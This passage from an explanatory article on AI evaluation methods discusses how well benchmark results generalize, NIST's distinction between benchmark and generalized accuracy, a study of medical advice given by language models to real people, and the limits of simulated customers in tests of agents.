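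This is the best evidence in the field that results from language models can carry over to new tasks. The researchers also trained a language model on the text of the questions to serve as a rival assessor. It did equally well on familiar tasks but fell to 0.79 on new tasks and dropped sharply on new benchmarks. The rating scales seem to capture something about difficulty that wording alone does not. Zhou and colleagues found a set of measurements along which average success changes gradually, which fits the smoothness assumption and gives interpolation a better basis.

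The predictions are much better for averages than for single questions. An AUROC of 0.75 means that, given one question the model gets right and one it gets wrong, the assessor ranks them in the wrong order about a quarter of the time, which is too often for someone deciding whether to trust a particular answer. The calibration errors are small, but they are averages over many questions, and the error on a particular benchmark may be larger. On new benchmarks, the predictions also lost the most accuracy for reasoning models, which have since become standard.

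Zhou and colleagues think the accuracy falls mainly because the 20 benchmarks leave gaps in the space of possible demands, and that filling those gaps would restore it, but they have not yet shown this. Their assessor also can't extrapolate far. It is a random forest, a type of program that averages outcomes from its training data, so it treats any demand above the highest level in that data as if it were at that level. The scales also cover only text. A long job that requires using software and dealing with other people may fail for reasons that none of the 18 scales covers, just as a covering array misses a factor that nobody listed.

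### NIST's two kinds of accuracy

Testers can use a benchmark score to estimate two different quantities, and the margin of error depends on which one they want. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (AI 800-3, 2026) distinguishes *benchmark accuracy*, a model's accuracy on the specific items in a benchmark, from *generalized accuracy*, its accuracy on the wider population of items that they represent.

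Suppose a benchmark has 200 questions, and a model always gets 140 right and the other 60 wrong. Its benchmark accuracy is exactly 70 percent. But if the 200 questions are a random sample of all the similar questions that someone could have written, the estimate of generalized accuracy, meaning accuracy on all those questions, has a 95 percent margin of error of 1.96 × √(0.7 × 0.3 / 200), or about 6.4 percentage points. Ten more runs on the same questions would not reduce that margin.

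Suppose instead that the model has a 70 percent chance of answering each question correctly. Ten runs of 200 questions then give 2,000 independent results, and both kinds of accuracy have a margin of 2 points. Most models fall between these two cases, as GPT-5 did on METR's tasks.

NIST's approach is to estimate how much the questions differ, using a generalized linear mixed model. A simple version is:

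logit(pᵢ) = μ + bᵢ

Here pᵢ is the model's chance of answering question i correctly, μ is its performance on a typical question, and bᵢ is how much easier or harder question i is than a typical one. The method treats the values of bᵢ as random draws from a bell curve and estimates the curve's width from the data. Generalized accuracy is the average of p over the curve. If μ is 2 and the standard deviation of b is also 2, the model has an 88 percent chance on a typical question but a generalized accuracy of about 78 percent, because hard questions lower the average more than easy ones raise it.

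This gives a more realistic margin of error than treating repeated runs as new evidence. But it assumes that the bell curve is roughly right and that the items are a fair sample of the population. For a medical examination, that population is the questions an examiner might set. It does not include vague messages from patients, so even a perfect estimate of generalized accuracy would not show how well a model responds to them.

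### Medical advice with real people

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2025) measured how much such a difference can matter in *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*. They gave 1,298 people medical scenarios drawn from ten written by doctors. Participants had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose a response, from self-care to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group that could use any source.

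The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models, and then replaced the participants with language models that simulated patients.

| Who worked through the scenarios | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| The models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | Less than 34.5% | Less than 44.2% |
| Simulated patients using the models | About 61% | About 57% |

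People who used a model did no better than the control group on either measure. Some left out important symptoms when they described the situation, and others did not follow the model's correct suggestion. Testing the model alone misses both problems, because the tester supplies all the facts and scores the model's own answer.

The simulated patients reproduced a little over half of the drop in naming conditions and none of the drop in choosing what to do. A developer who tested only with simulated patients would have badly underestimated the problem. Bean and colleagues also found that standard medical benchmarks did not predict the failures, and they recommend testing such systems with real users before releasing them to the public.

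The study has limits. The participants were acting out a scenario, and people who are really ill may describe their symptoms with more care or with less. Ten scenarios are a small sample of medicine. The three models date from 2024, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing details, which could shrink the gap. Higher scores for models tested without users would not show that it has shrunk.

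### Simulated customers in tests of agents

Developers of customer-service agents face the same problem, because an agent's success depends partly on what the customer says. Many use benchmarks such as τ-bench, in which a second language model plays a customer who wants, for example, to return an order. The agent has to follow the shop's rules and make the right changes to the shop's database.

The case for simulated customers is mainly practical. They can repeat the same request after every software update, and they let developers try thousands of conversations that would be too slow or expensive to stage with people. They can also expose obvious faults, such as an agent granting a refund the rules forbid.

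Customers simulated by language models may not give an accurate success rate. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared them with people from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria on τ-bench's retail tasks. An agent's success rate varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which language model played the customer. Simulated customers made agents look better than they were on moderately difficult tasks and worse on hard ones. They were the poorest substitutes for speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English.

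*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compares customers simulated by language models with real people on τ-bench. The simulated customers were too cooperative and too uniform, and they rarely showed the frustration or vagueness of real customers. Agents therefore succeeded more often with them than with people. More capable language models did not necessarily simulate customers more realistically.

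Simulated customers make test results hard to interpret. A model may succeed only because the simulated customer explains everything clearly, or fail because the customer makes a mistake. Developers can read a conversation to see which side was at fault, but reading thousands of conversations is slow.

Testers could instead repeat a random sample of the simulated tasks with people and correct the simulated results for the average difference, as car testers can do with track runs. In both cases, this saves effort only if the simulated and real results seldom disagree on the same task.
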